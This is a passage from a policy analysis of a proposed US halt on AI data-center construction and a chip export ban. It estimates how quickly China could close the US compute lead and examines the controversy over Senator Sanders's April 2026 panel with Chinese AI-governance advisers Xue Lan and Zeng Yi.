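Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is about seven to one. An earlier Epoch AI count of large computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China 15 percent, or five to one. The American lead may have grown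 between the two estimates, but their methods differ too much to be sure. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data, cautioned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

Ownership figures show an even wider gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing time Chinese companies rent abroad.

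Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The estimate combined evidence from indictments and press investigations with assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected, and the true amount smuggled could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have had nearly 3 million H100-equivalents in total, still far less than Google.

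The US lead in computing power is large, but much of the hardware is very new. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, up 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce another 23 million in 2026. If American sites take 72 percent of those as well, the United States will end the year with roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them less than a year old.

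The bill's critics, including Warner and Fetterman, assumed that new construction largely determines how fast American compute grows, and at this pace it clearly does. But the pace also means that the starting date of a halt matters. If Congress had frozen construction in March 2026, China would have had a much smaller total to match than if Congress did so a year later.

### How many chips China can make

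Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output for the year would therefore equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total.

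David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave a lower estimate in *AI American Dream*. He cited figures from the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, and reported that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. The two estimates are broadly consistent, because Epoch compared Huawei with one American company and Feith compared it with all American production.

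Huawei's main obstacle is memory. An AI chip needs a constant supply of data, and the best chips get it from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make their own stacks, which will go into only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, which suits only some tasks.

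If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it could be making about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's likely output.

Huawei also depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

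The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about processor production. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to them. This does not contradict Epoch's forecast for the next two years, because processors are of limited use without enough memory, but it suggests that Chinese output could rise quickly once the memory shortage eased.

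In one such case, Epoch estimates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory production grew about eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Epoch regards even this as a failure to catch up, because Nvidia could produce nearly 100 million in 2028. But that comparison assumes that American companies are still building data centers to put Nvidia's chips in. During a halt, China would be catching up with a total that had largely stopped growing, and an extra 12 to 18 million a year would be very large compared with the 30 million the United States is likely to have at the end of 2026.

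### Nvidia's sales to China

China can also buy American chips, within limits that the US and Chinese governments have both changed repeatedly. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. After meeting President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the administration began reviewing H200 export applications case by case in January 2026. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

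Beijing then delayed the chips. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, although those companies are short of compute. The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

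On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong would add about 30 percent to the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. That figure counts each H200 as one H100, since the two perform about the same number of operations per second, though the H200 has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s would also exceed China's total stock at the end of 2025.

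The United States could lose its AI lead by halting data center construction at home or by selling China the chips to build faster. The Trump administration attacked Sanders for proposing a halt while permitting some chip sales to China, though only small quantities have arrived so far.

### Electricity

China's biggest lead over the United States is in electricity. Tarun Chhabra, the head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, after retirements, in 2024. That was over ten times as much as the United States added. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, also said that China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a margin of 15 percent. Anthropic has an interest in how Congress sees China,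 because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter chip controls. But Chhabra cited outside sources for China's lead in electricity, and that lead is not by itself an argument for chip controls.

China has far more electricity than its AI chips could use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. At that rate, 30 million H100-equivalents would need about 63 gigawatts, less than a sixth of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Cooling would take more power, and much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which usually generate well below their maximum. Even so, China could probably power as much compute as the United States has now if it could get the chips.

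American companies can buy the chips but often struggle to get enough electricity, which would limit the growth of American compute even if Congress rejected the bill. The United States would therefore lose slightly less from a halt. The American shortage also means that China's electricity could become a serious advantage later, if its memory manufacturers solved their problems while American construction was still halted.

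### How long China would need

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how long a halt would take to erase the lead. Suppose the United States starts with *R* times as much compute as China. China's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and America's by a factor of *u*. After *t* years, the American lead has shrunk from *R* to *R* × (*u*/*g*)^*t*. It reaches one, which means parity, when

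*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*/*u*).

If *u* is equal to *g* or larger, China never catches up.

The first three rows of the table below are illustrations with round numbers. The other three use the estimates above, starting from a ratio of 7.2 (72 percent divided by 10 percent) and a Chinese total of 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output of 880,000 would raise that total by 44 percent in a year. If smugglers also brought in as much as they did in 2025, which Epoch estimates at about 480,000, China's compute would grow by 68 percent. Adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would make that 98 percent.

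| Case | *R* | *g* | *u* | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: China doubles each year | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Illustration: China grows by half each year | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Illustration: China doubles, US replaces some chips | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Huawei's 2026 output only | 7.2 | 1.44 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Huawei's output and smuggling | 7.2 | 1.68 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Huawei's output, smuggling and the H200s | 7.2 | 1.98 | 1 | 2.9 |

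In the last three rows, the United States would still have 3.6 to 5 times as much compute as China after one year, and 1.8 to 3.5 times as much after two years.

The formula assumes that China keeps growing at the same rate, which is doubtful because Huawei is using up its foreign memory this year and China could release the H200s in Hong Kong only once. The estimates also leave out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Including them would raise the estimate of Chinese growth somewhat.

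If a halt began at the end of 2026, China would have to go from 3 or 4 million H100-equivalents to about 30 million to match the US. Domestic production of around 1 million a year would barely change the ratio before 2029. If Chinese memory production then expanded as fast as in Epoch's optimistic case, China would reach 30 million around 2030 or 2031, about four years into the halt. If it expanded more slowly, parity could take a decade or more, unless China obtained many more foreign chips.

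How long China would need to catch up depends more on how fast its compute grows than on the size of the initial American lead. If China doubles its compute every year, raising that lead from fivefold to tenfold adds only one year. In the illustrations, cutting China's growth from 100 percent to 50 percent a year adds 1.7 years.

Growth in American computing power during the halt could matter most, and it depends on whether the bill's ban on "upgrading" covers chip replacement. If it does not, companies could add a great deal of computing power without new buildings. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. If all American sites used Blackwell chips and moved a fifth of their power to Rubin in a year, their total computing power would grow by about 88 percent, faster than China's in two of the three estimates.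 Companies could not keep that up for long without still better chips, and Nvidia's figure may not hold for every kind of work. Still, if Congress wanted to slow construction and keep the lead, expressly permitting chip replacement could achieve much of that.

Replacing chips would spare communities new buildings and new demand for power, but it would defeat part of the bill's purpose. AI would keep advancing quickly, which is what Sanders most wants to prevent.

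### From compute to models

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that compute should be the main measure of technological competition between the United States and China. Compute is a good measure of what a country can do over several years, but it doesn't reliably show whose models are better at a given moment. In late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by months, although Huawei's chips trailed Nvidia's by years and the United States had about seven times as much compute as China.

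Copying is part of the explanation. Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee that Chinese developers stay "right on our heels" by distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. A halt in construction would not stop it, because American companies would still be offering their models to customers. Copying can bring Chinese models close to American ones much sooner than the table suggests, but it is less likely to put them ahead, because it relies on having a stronger model to imitate.

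Better algorithms would help both countries during a halt. Researchers regularly find ways to get the same performance from less compute, and they would continue to do so in existing data centers. American researchers would have more compute for experiments than Chinese researchers for at least the first few years, but Chinese researchers would still have a stronger reason to economize on it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

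Much of America's AI compute is not used by the leading developers, either to train new models or to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI companies. During a halt, OpenAI or Anthropic could outbid other users for space in existing data centers. If frontier developers used a third of American compute, for example, they could triple their share without any construction. Other businesses would face higher prices or worse service, and the developers could make this gain only once.

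China might find it easier to concentrate its compute. Its six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they probably have fewer paying customers to serve. The government could also direct several companies to pool their chips. But China has not built a data center as powerful as the largest American ones. Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. That implies Colossus 2 has the capacity of a little over 1 million H100 chips, and matching it would have taken more than half of all the AI chips China had at the end of 2025.

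The US advantage in chip quality is larger than comparisons in H100-equivalents suggest. The unit measures a chip's theoretical operations per second and leaves out software, memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. But Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its data. By that measure, its output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1 percent. Huawei also connects far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which may partly make up for the weakness of each chip.

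New chips have improved faster at running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, than at raw computation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. If a halt prevented American companies from installing new chips, they would therefore lose more useful work than the table shows.

For these reasons, it is hard to predict from America's lead in compute when China's best model would overtake America's. If American developers stopped improving their models, China could catch up within months. But a halt in construction would not stop their progress, since they could still improve their algorithms and use more of the existing compute. America's lead in models would most likely shrink gradually, at first because new American models came out more slowly and later because China had more compute to train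 its own.

Whether that would be a disaster depends partly on how useful a short lead is. Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that even six days could matter. He said an American developer whose model could find security flaws would have six days to fix them before China had a similar model, while a six-day Chinese lead would give China time to exploit them. His remarks appear in Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). His argument implies that losing the lead would be dangerous, but also that the United States could give up most of a several-month lead and keep much of the benefit. Fixing flaws in widely used software takes longer than six days, however, so a somewhat longer lead would be more valuable than Mast's example suggests.

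### What the export ban would do to China

The bill's export ban could slow the growth the table shows for China. The Commerce Department can currently license H200 sales to China. The bill would block those sales while the ban was in force, unless China had comparable laws.

The ban's immediate effect would be modest because Nvidia has already stopped shipping the H200 to China and Beijing has restricted its import. The ban would matter more if either government changed its policy. In the table, keeping the 600,000 H200s out of China adds almost a year to the time China would need.

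Chinese companies can also rent computing time in countries such as Malaysia without importing a chip. The administration has been closing this route without the bill, and on November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that many lawmakers considered the existing controls full of loopholes, and that the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access.

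Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a license.

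Sanders's ban covers hardware exports but does not mention rented computing time. A Chinese company might still rent American chips in a country with comparable laws, or in a foreign data center that bought its chips before the ban. The November rule would therefore remain useful even if Congress passed the bill.

A halt would probably increase chip smuggling. Smugglers supplied about a third of China's compute through 2025 despite the controls, and a halt could make their work easier by leaving manufacturers with unsold stock. American buyers currently take almost everything the industry can make. The Institute for Progress reported that when Nvidia paused production of the H200 for China early in 2026, it moved the capacity to chips for American customers. If those customers stopped buying, factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea would have a lot of spare capacity.

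Under existing controls, those factories still could not legally supply Huawei with advanced memory. But memory is Huawei's most severe shortage, and a surplus would lower the price. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could provide, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch called this implausible, because the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and noted that Nvidia would still be far ahead. If American construction were frozen, though, three years of such output would match the American total of late 2026. Even a fraction of that output would let China catch up considerably sooner, so a halt would make enforcing the memory controls much more important.

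### Chips made in Taiwan

Most of the chips the ban is supposed to control are made outside the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Stanford HAI notes that the company makes almost every leading AI chip. If the ban applied only to goods leaving the United States, Nvidia could ship chips directly from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia.

It would probably reach further than that. The bill takes its definitions of exports and reexports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the existing controls. The Commerce Department already applies those controls to many foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. The November rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster. A shipment of Nvidia's best chips from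 Taiwan to Malaysia would therefore very likely count.

The bill also bans less advanced chips, but applying the ban to those made abroad is harder because the bill does not expressly extend American jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. The department might have to write a broader rule, and a company could challenge it by citing the sponsors' summary, which refers to "US-origin" chips. H200s for China avoid this problem. Under the January arrangement, they first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff, so sending them on to China is an ordinary export.

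The ban would not restrict chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China. It also does not appear to cover chipmaking machines, because their purpose is to make chips, not to run AI models. The existing controls on those machines, which do much to hold Huawei back, would have to continue separately.

### Whether China's laws could be comparable

China could try to qualify for American chips by pointing to its own AI regulations. Since 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots and similar services for a security assessment and to register their algorithms with the government. On paper, this resembles the bill's requirement that the US federal government review AI products before release. In some respects China regulates new models more tightly than the United States does.

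But the Chinese rules are largely meant to control information, including political content, while the bill calls for reviews that protect privacy and civil rights as well as safety. A Commerce Secretary who considered the laws' purposes probably wouldn't call them comparable.

China would have even more trouble meeting the conditions on subsidies and union jobs, since Beijing and local governments subsidize AI heavily and China does not permit independent unions. A strict secretary would therefore exclude China for the foreseeable future, but one who considered only the review of AI products might not.

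A president who wanted to sell chips to China could appoint a lenient secretary, so the ban's effect on China is less certain than the sponsors suggest.

### Building in allied countries

The export ban would also stop American companies from building abroad, which is the easiest way for them to keep growing during a halt. About 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China. Without an export ban, companies could move much of their planned construction to Britain, Japan, the Gulf states or Southeast Asia. Getting permits and power would delay them, and some of their sites would be less secure, but their compute would continue to grow, and *u* in the formula would stay well above one.

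The ban would rule most of that out, and it would be harsher on American companies than the November rule. That rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. It exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction, while the bill has no such exemption.

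Together, the halt and the ban would leave Nvidia with very few customers to whom it could legally sell chips for new AI data centers. Nvidia's sales pay for the research that keeps it ahead of Huawei, so a long halt could eventually reduce the American advantage in chip design as well as in the number of chips. Huawei could not take over those customers at once, because its whole output for 2026 is under 4 percent of Nvidia's and Chinese companies already want more chips than they can get. But if Huawei's production reached the levels in Epoch's optimistic case around 2030, it could offer chips to countries that American companies had been unable to supply for years. Kimball's worry that worldwide adoption matters more than having the best models would then be partly justified.

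An exemption for American companies in allied countries would reduce this drawback. It would also weaken the halt, because the companies could keep developing more powerful AI in Britain or Japan.

The ban is also a doubtful way to get China to negotiate. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong while its own companies were short of compute, because it would rather build a domestic chip industry. So it is unlikely to rewrite its labor laws or end its subsidies for the right to buy more American chips. The ban would put much more pressure on American allies, which want Nvidia's chips and have no equivalent of Huawei, than on China.

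## The invitation to two Chinese experts and the Fox News report

A month after announcing the bill, Sanders invited two Chinese experts on AI governance, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to a public discussion at the US Capitol, held on the evening of Wednesday, April 29, 2026. Sanders chaired it, and the two guests joined by video from Beijing, where it was 7 a.m. on Thursday. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and streamed live.

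Because of the time difference, some Chinese accounts date the event to April 30. One of them, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, calls it a "public meeting" titled "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

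Sanders had said in March that American leaders should work with China's on AI, and the discussion was a small step in that direction. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described the discussion as a break with the dominant view in both parties that the two countries are in a race.

### Who Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are

Xue is a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He directs its Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of Schwarzman College, which runs a master's program mainly for foreign students. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists him as a nonresident senior fellow in its China center. According to its profile of him, he has two master's degrees from the State University of New York at Stony Brook and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, where he is still an adjunct professor. He also taught at George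 Washington University. He belongs to a United Nations committee of experts on public administration and to the leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

According to a 2026 University of Hong Kong conference biography, he also holds two posts that connect him to the Chinese government: counselor of the State Council (China's cabinet) and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance.

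Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he studies AI modeled on the brain, and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists his work for the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and for expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* notes that he has briefed the Security Council on AI. In China he sits on the committee that Xue chairs and on a national subcommittee on AI ethics.

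Both men had warned about AI for years before Sanders invited them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that Zeng signed the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Xue coauthored a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. Given this record, they are unlikely to have taken up the subject to persuade Americans to slow down.

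### Officials, academics or advisers?

The committee that links the two men to the government has several English names because translators render its Chinese title differently. It belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Tsinghua University, and its job is to advise. It is best known for a set of ethical norms, published in 2021, which called for keeping AI under human control at all times. Xue described the committee's principles as "general guidance" in the transcript that accompanies Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

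Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies that deal with AI, notes that some principles from the science ministry's expert committees have influenced the wording of major documents, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the binding rules come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the ministry's part in domestic AI regulation is now largely indirect.

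"Advisers" is the best word for Xue and Zeng. Singer and colleagues call Xue an "important external adviser" to the State Council. Fox News called Xue and Zeng "officials", which suggests that they can issue rules or speak for the government, but their positions don't give them that power. "Academics" describes their main jobs but omits their ties to the government. Chinese professors often bring policy ideas to the country's leaders, and the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials, so a Tsinghua dean is less independent of the government than a dean at MIT.

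Zeng comes closer to being an official, because Beijing's city government oversees his institute. The supervising agency is the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University. Beijing-AISI says the institute's work includes monitoring AI risks and evaluating models.

Their position limited both what Sanders could get from the discussion and the harm it could do. The two men could report American concerns to people in the Chinese government, but they could not agree to a pause or promise that Beijing would consider one. Sheehan describes this as a common problem in dealing with China, where the people best able to talk to Americans often have little real power.

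### What Fox News reported

Fox News published its article on April 27 or 28. The article quotes a post from "Monday", which was April 27, and Political Bytes (2026) published a very similar account dated April 28. Fox News wrote that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" while supporting policies that critics said would make it harder for America to compete with Beijing.

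Fox News quoted four people on the panel itself:

- Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He said Americans should ask about child safety, the effects on communities and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in those discussions.
- Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote on X that Tsinghua had direct ties to the party. He pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus AI, a startup whose founders had moved to Singapore, and had kept the founders from leaving China during its review. Sanders, he wrote, wanted to give the same government "a seat at the table".
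- Steve Guest, a conservative commentator, called Sanders a communist and found it "a bit on the nose" that he was looking to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership on AI.
- The podcast host who goes by Comfortably Smug posted an expletive.

Only Sobolik and Harrigan gave an argument. Sobolik's is more careful, but the topics he listed are mostly domestic, and Congress can deal with them without hearing from anyone in China. The panel's announced subject was AI's risk to humanity and international cooperation to reduce it. It is hard to see how Americans could explore cooperation with China without talking to Chinese people who have some connection to their government.

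Harrigan's example shows that Beijing guards its AI companies closely, and it is a fair warning against expecting generosity. But the panel did not offer China a company or a technology. A government that can cancel a finished deal and keep a company's founders from leaving, as Beijing did with Manus, could probably also make its AI companies pause if it decided that a pause was in its interest.

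The other critics quoted in the Fox News article were criticizing the proposed moratorium, not the panel. Warner made his "idiocy" remark about the bill in March. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition warned of "rationing access to digital services" in criticizing a construction freeze, and the Center for Data Innovation said the bill relied on "well-worn anxieties".

Fox News quoted two Republicans on AI policy in general. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had contrasted Chinese state control with American free markets in a February policy review, before the bill existed. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Fox News did not report any opinion about the panel from Warner, Guthrie, Cruz or the two industry-minded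 groups.

Fox News itself connected the two disputes, writing that Sanders was already under criticism for the moratorium and was "now" facing "more heat" over his guests. A reader could easily conclude that Warner and the data center industry objected to the guests, or that the guests had something to do with the bill. Fox News gave no evidence that Xue or Zeng had any part in it.

The panel is connected to the bill in a way that Fox News did not explore. The bill's critics say China would not join a pause, and talking with Chinese advisers is one way to find out whether that is true. Fox News also left out the bill's export ban, and this omission made it easier to present the panel and the bill as parts of one policy of helping Beijing.

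### Names, titles and missing details

After giving the guests' full names, the Fox News article called them "Lan" and "Yi", which are their given names. Chinese family names come first, so the two men are Professor Xue and Professor Zeng. The article then attributed a remark to a "Li" about being "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees" in China. No one named Li was on the panel, and Fox News was apparently referring to Zeng.

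The slip matters because the quotation was the article's best evidence that one of the guests had influence with the Chinese government. The quotation, from a 2025 interview with *Time* magazine, supports calling Zeng a policy adviser but does not establish that he held a government office.

Fox News also reported that both men had promoted governance systems that would give China a larger role in writing the world's AI rules. It cited Zeng's support for mandatory safety frameworks and international cooperation, and his work on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It also cited a national AI safety body that Xue had helped set up with party backing.

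This was apparently the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues found that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions of AI. They thought the government supported it largely because it wanted a part in those discussions. So Fox News was right that Beijing has an interest in sending such experts abroad. But a larger Chinese role in international rules does not have to make Americans less safe. For example, a rule against letting AI control nuclear weapons could benefit both countries.

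The article did not mention Krueger or explain that the Chinese guests would appear by video. It said Zeng would be "in attendance", which suggested a visit to the Capitol. The confusion continued after the event, when Domino Theory described both men as "on stage" with Sanders.

Sanders's office had not replied to Fox News when the article appeared. The article included no defense of the invitation, although Fox News could have quoted what Sanders had said in March about working with China.

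### Criticism from the administration, Congress and investors

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the criticism before the panel began. In a post on X, he accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to asking Hugo Chavez, Venezuela's late socialist president, for advice on the American economy, and said Sanders had done that too, 20 years earlier. Domino Theory has the fullest version of that part of the post. Responsible Statecraft quoted Bessent's argument that the real danger to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

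Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, called China's involvement "concerning". Stoll reported his comment on the day of the event in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Stoll also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense software company Palantir, who said that China was "desperate to use the left" to slow the United States down. Lonsdale thought it hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or only naive. He also said that the United States had a "significant civilizational lead" in the economic and military uses of AI, though one public discussion would not much threaten a lead that large.

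The Daily Wire made stronger claims about Tsinghua than Fox News did. Stoll wrote that the university works closely with China's government and military and has links to cyber-espionage against the United States. She cited a 2018 case in which Chinese hackers targeted networks in Alaska around the time of the state's trade talks with China. These are serious concerns for an American laboratory considering a joint project with Tsinghua. But Stoll did not report that Xue had any role in espionage, and Zeng does not work at Tsinghua.

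The most severe accusation came from Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, who called Sanders "a threat to national security" on the morning of April 29. The liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) quoted more of the remark, and Particle News reported that he made it in a Fox Business interview.

The reasons Crawford gave in the published remarks were political. He said that Sanders had visited the Soviet Union during the Cold War, "embraces Chinese communism" and was a communist. Crawford's job gives him access to secret intelligence, so a viewer might have assumed he knew of a particular danger, but Particle News noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

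Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, told the Fox host Maria Bartiromo that it was "crazy" to hold an AI panel with Chinese scientists, given China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft. He wanted "extreme protections" against Chinese infiltration of American technology, according to a summary from Fox. The summary is undated, so McCormick may have spoken after the event.

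### Legitimacy, influence and secrets

These critics accused Sanders of giving the Chinese Communist Party legitimacy, letting Beijing shape American rules, and putting American technology at risk. The event was public, which is a good answer to the fear about technology but a poor one to the complaint about legitimacy.

Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, made the complaint about legitimacy most directly, two weeks after the panel. He wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that the guests' presence "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". An invitation from a famous senator brings some prestige, and a live broadcast spreads it. Beijing wants a larger voice on AI and probably did not object.

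But Xue and Zeng already had positions at the United Nations, and Xue also had one at Brookings in Washington, so a 75-minute panel by video added little. Governments had also gone much further than Sanders. Britain invited China to its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy, and the United States and China both signed the summit's declaration.

Invitations like these can also strengthen the people in China who want more caution. Singer and colleagues concluded that the Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. The effect has been modest so far, since China's leaders still put economic growth first and the new safety association does not appear to test models itself. Still, Americans who want China to be more careful have a reason to give its more cautious experts some attention.

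Harrigan and Bessent were more worried about influence. The panel had no formal power over American rules, since it was not a committee hearing and had nothing to vote on, and Sanders had published his bill five weeks earlier. Foreign experts could have influenced Congress only by persuading people at an event anyone could watch, which is much less concerning than secret lobbying would be.

Even on a live broadcast, people who advise the Chinese government have good reasons not to criticize it in front of an American senator. None of the four speakers was a specialist in Chinese politics who could have challenged a flattering account of China's AI rules. Sanders could have reduced this problem by inviting one and by telling the audience more about his guests' government posts. When he welcomed them, he named only Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI.

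Bessent's point about global standards is harder to dismiss, because it applies to the panel's purpose as well as its guest list. If the United States and China agreed on safety standards, the United States would no longer be setting them alone. Whether that is a loss depends on whether it could get China to follow standards that China had no part in writing. For products sold in America it probably could, because Chinese companies would have to comply to reach American customers. It would have much less control over the kind of case the panel was about, in which a Chinese laboratory develops a dangerous model and uses it in China.

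Of the fears about this event, the one about secrets applies least. Xue and Zeng spoke from thousands of miles away and had no access to the Capitol or its computers. Tegmark and Krueger work at universities, not at the companies that develop frontier models, and anyone watching the livestream could hear what they told Xue and Zeng.

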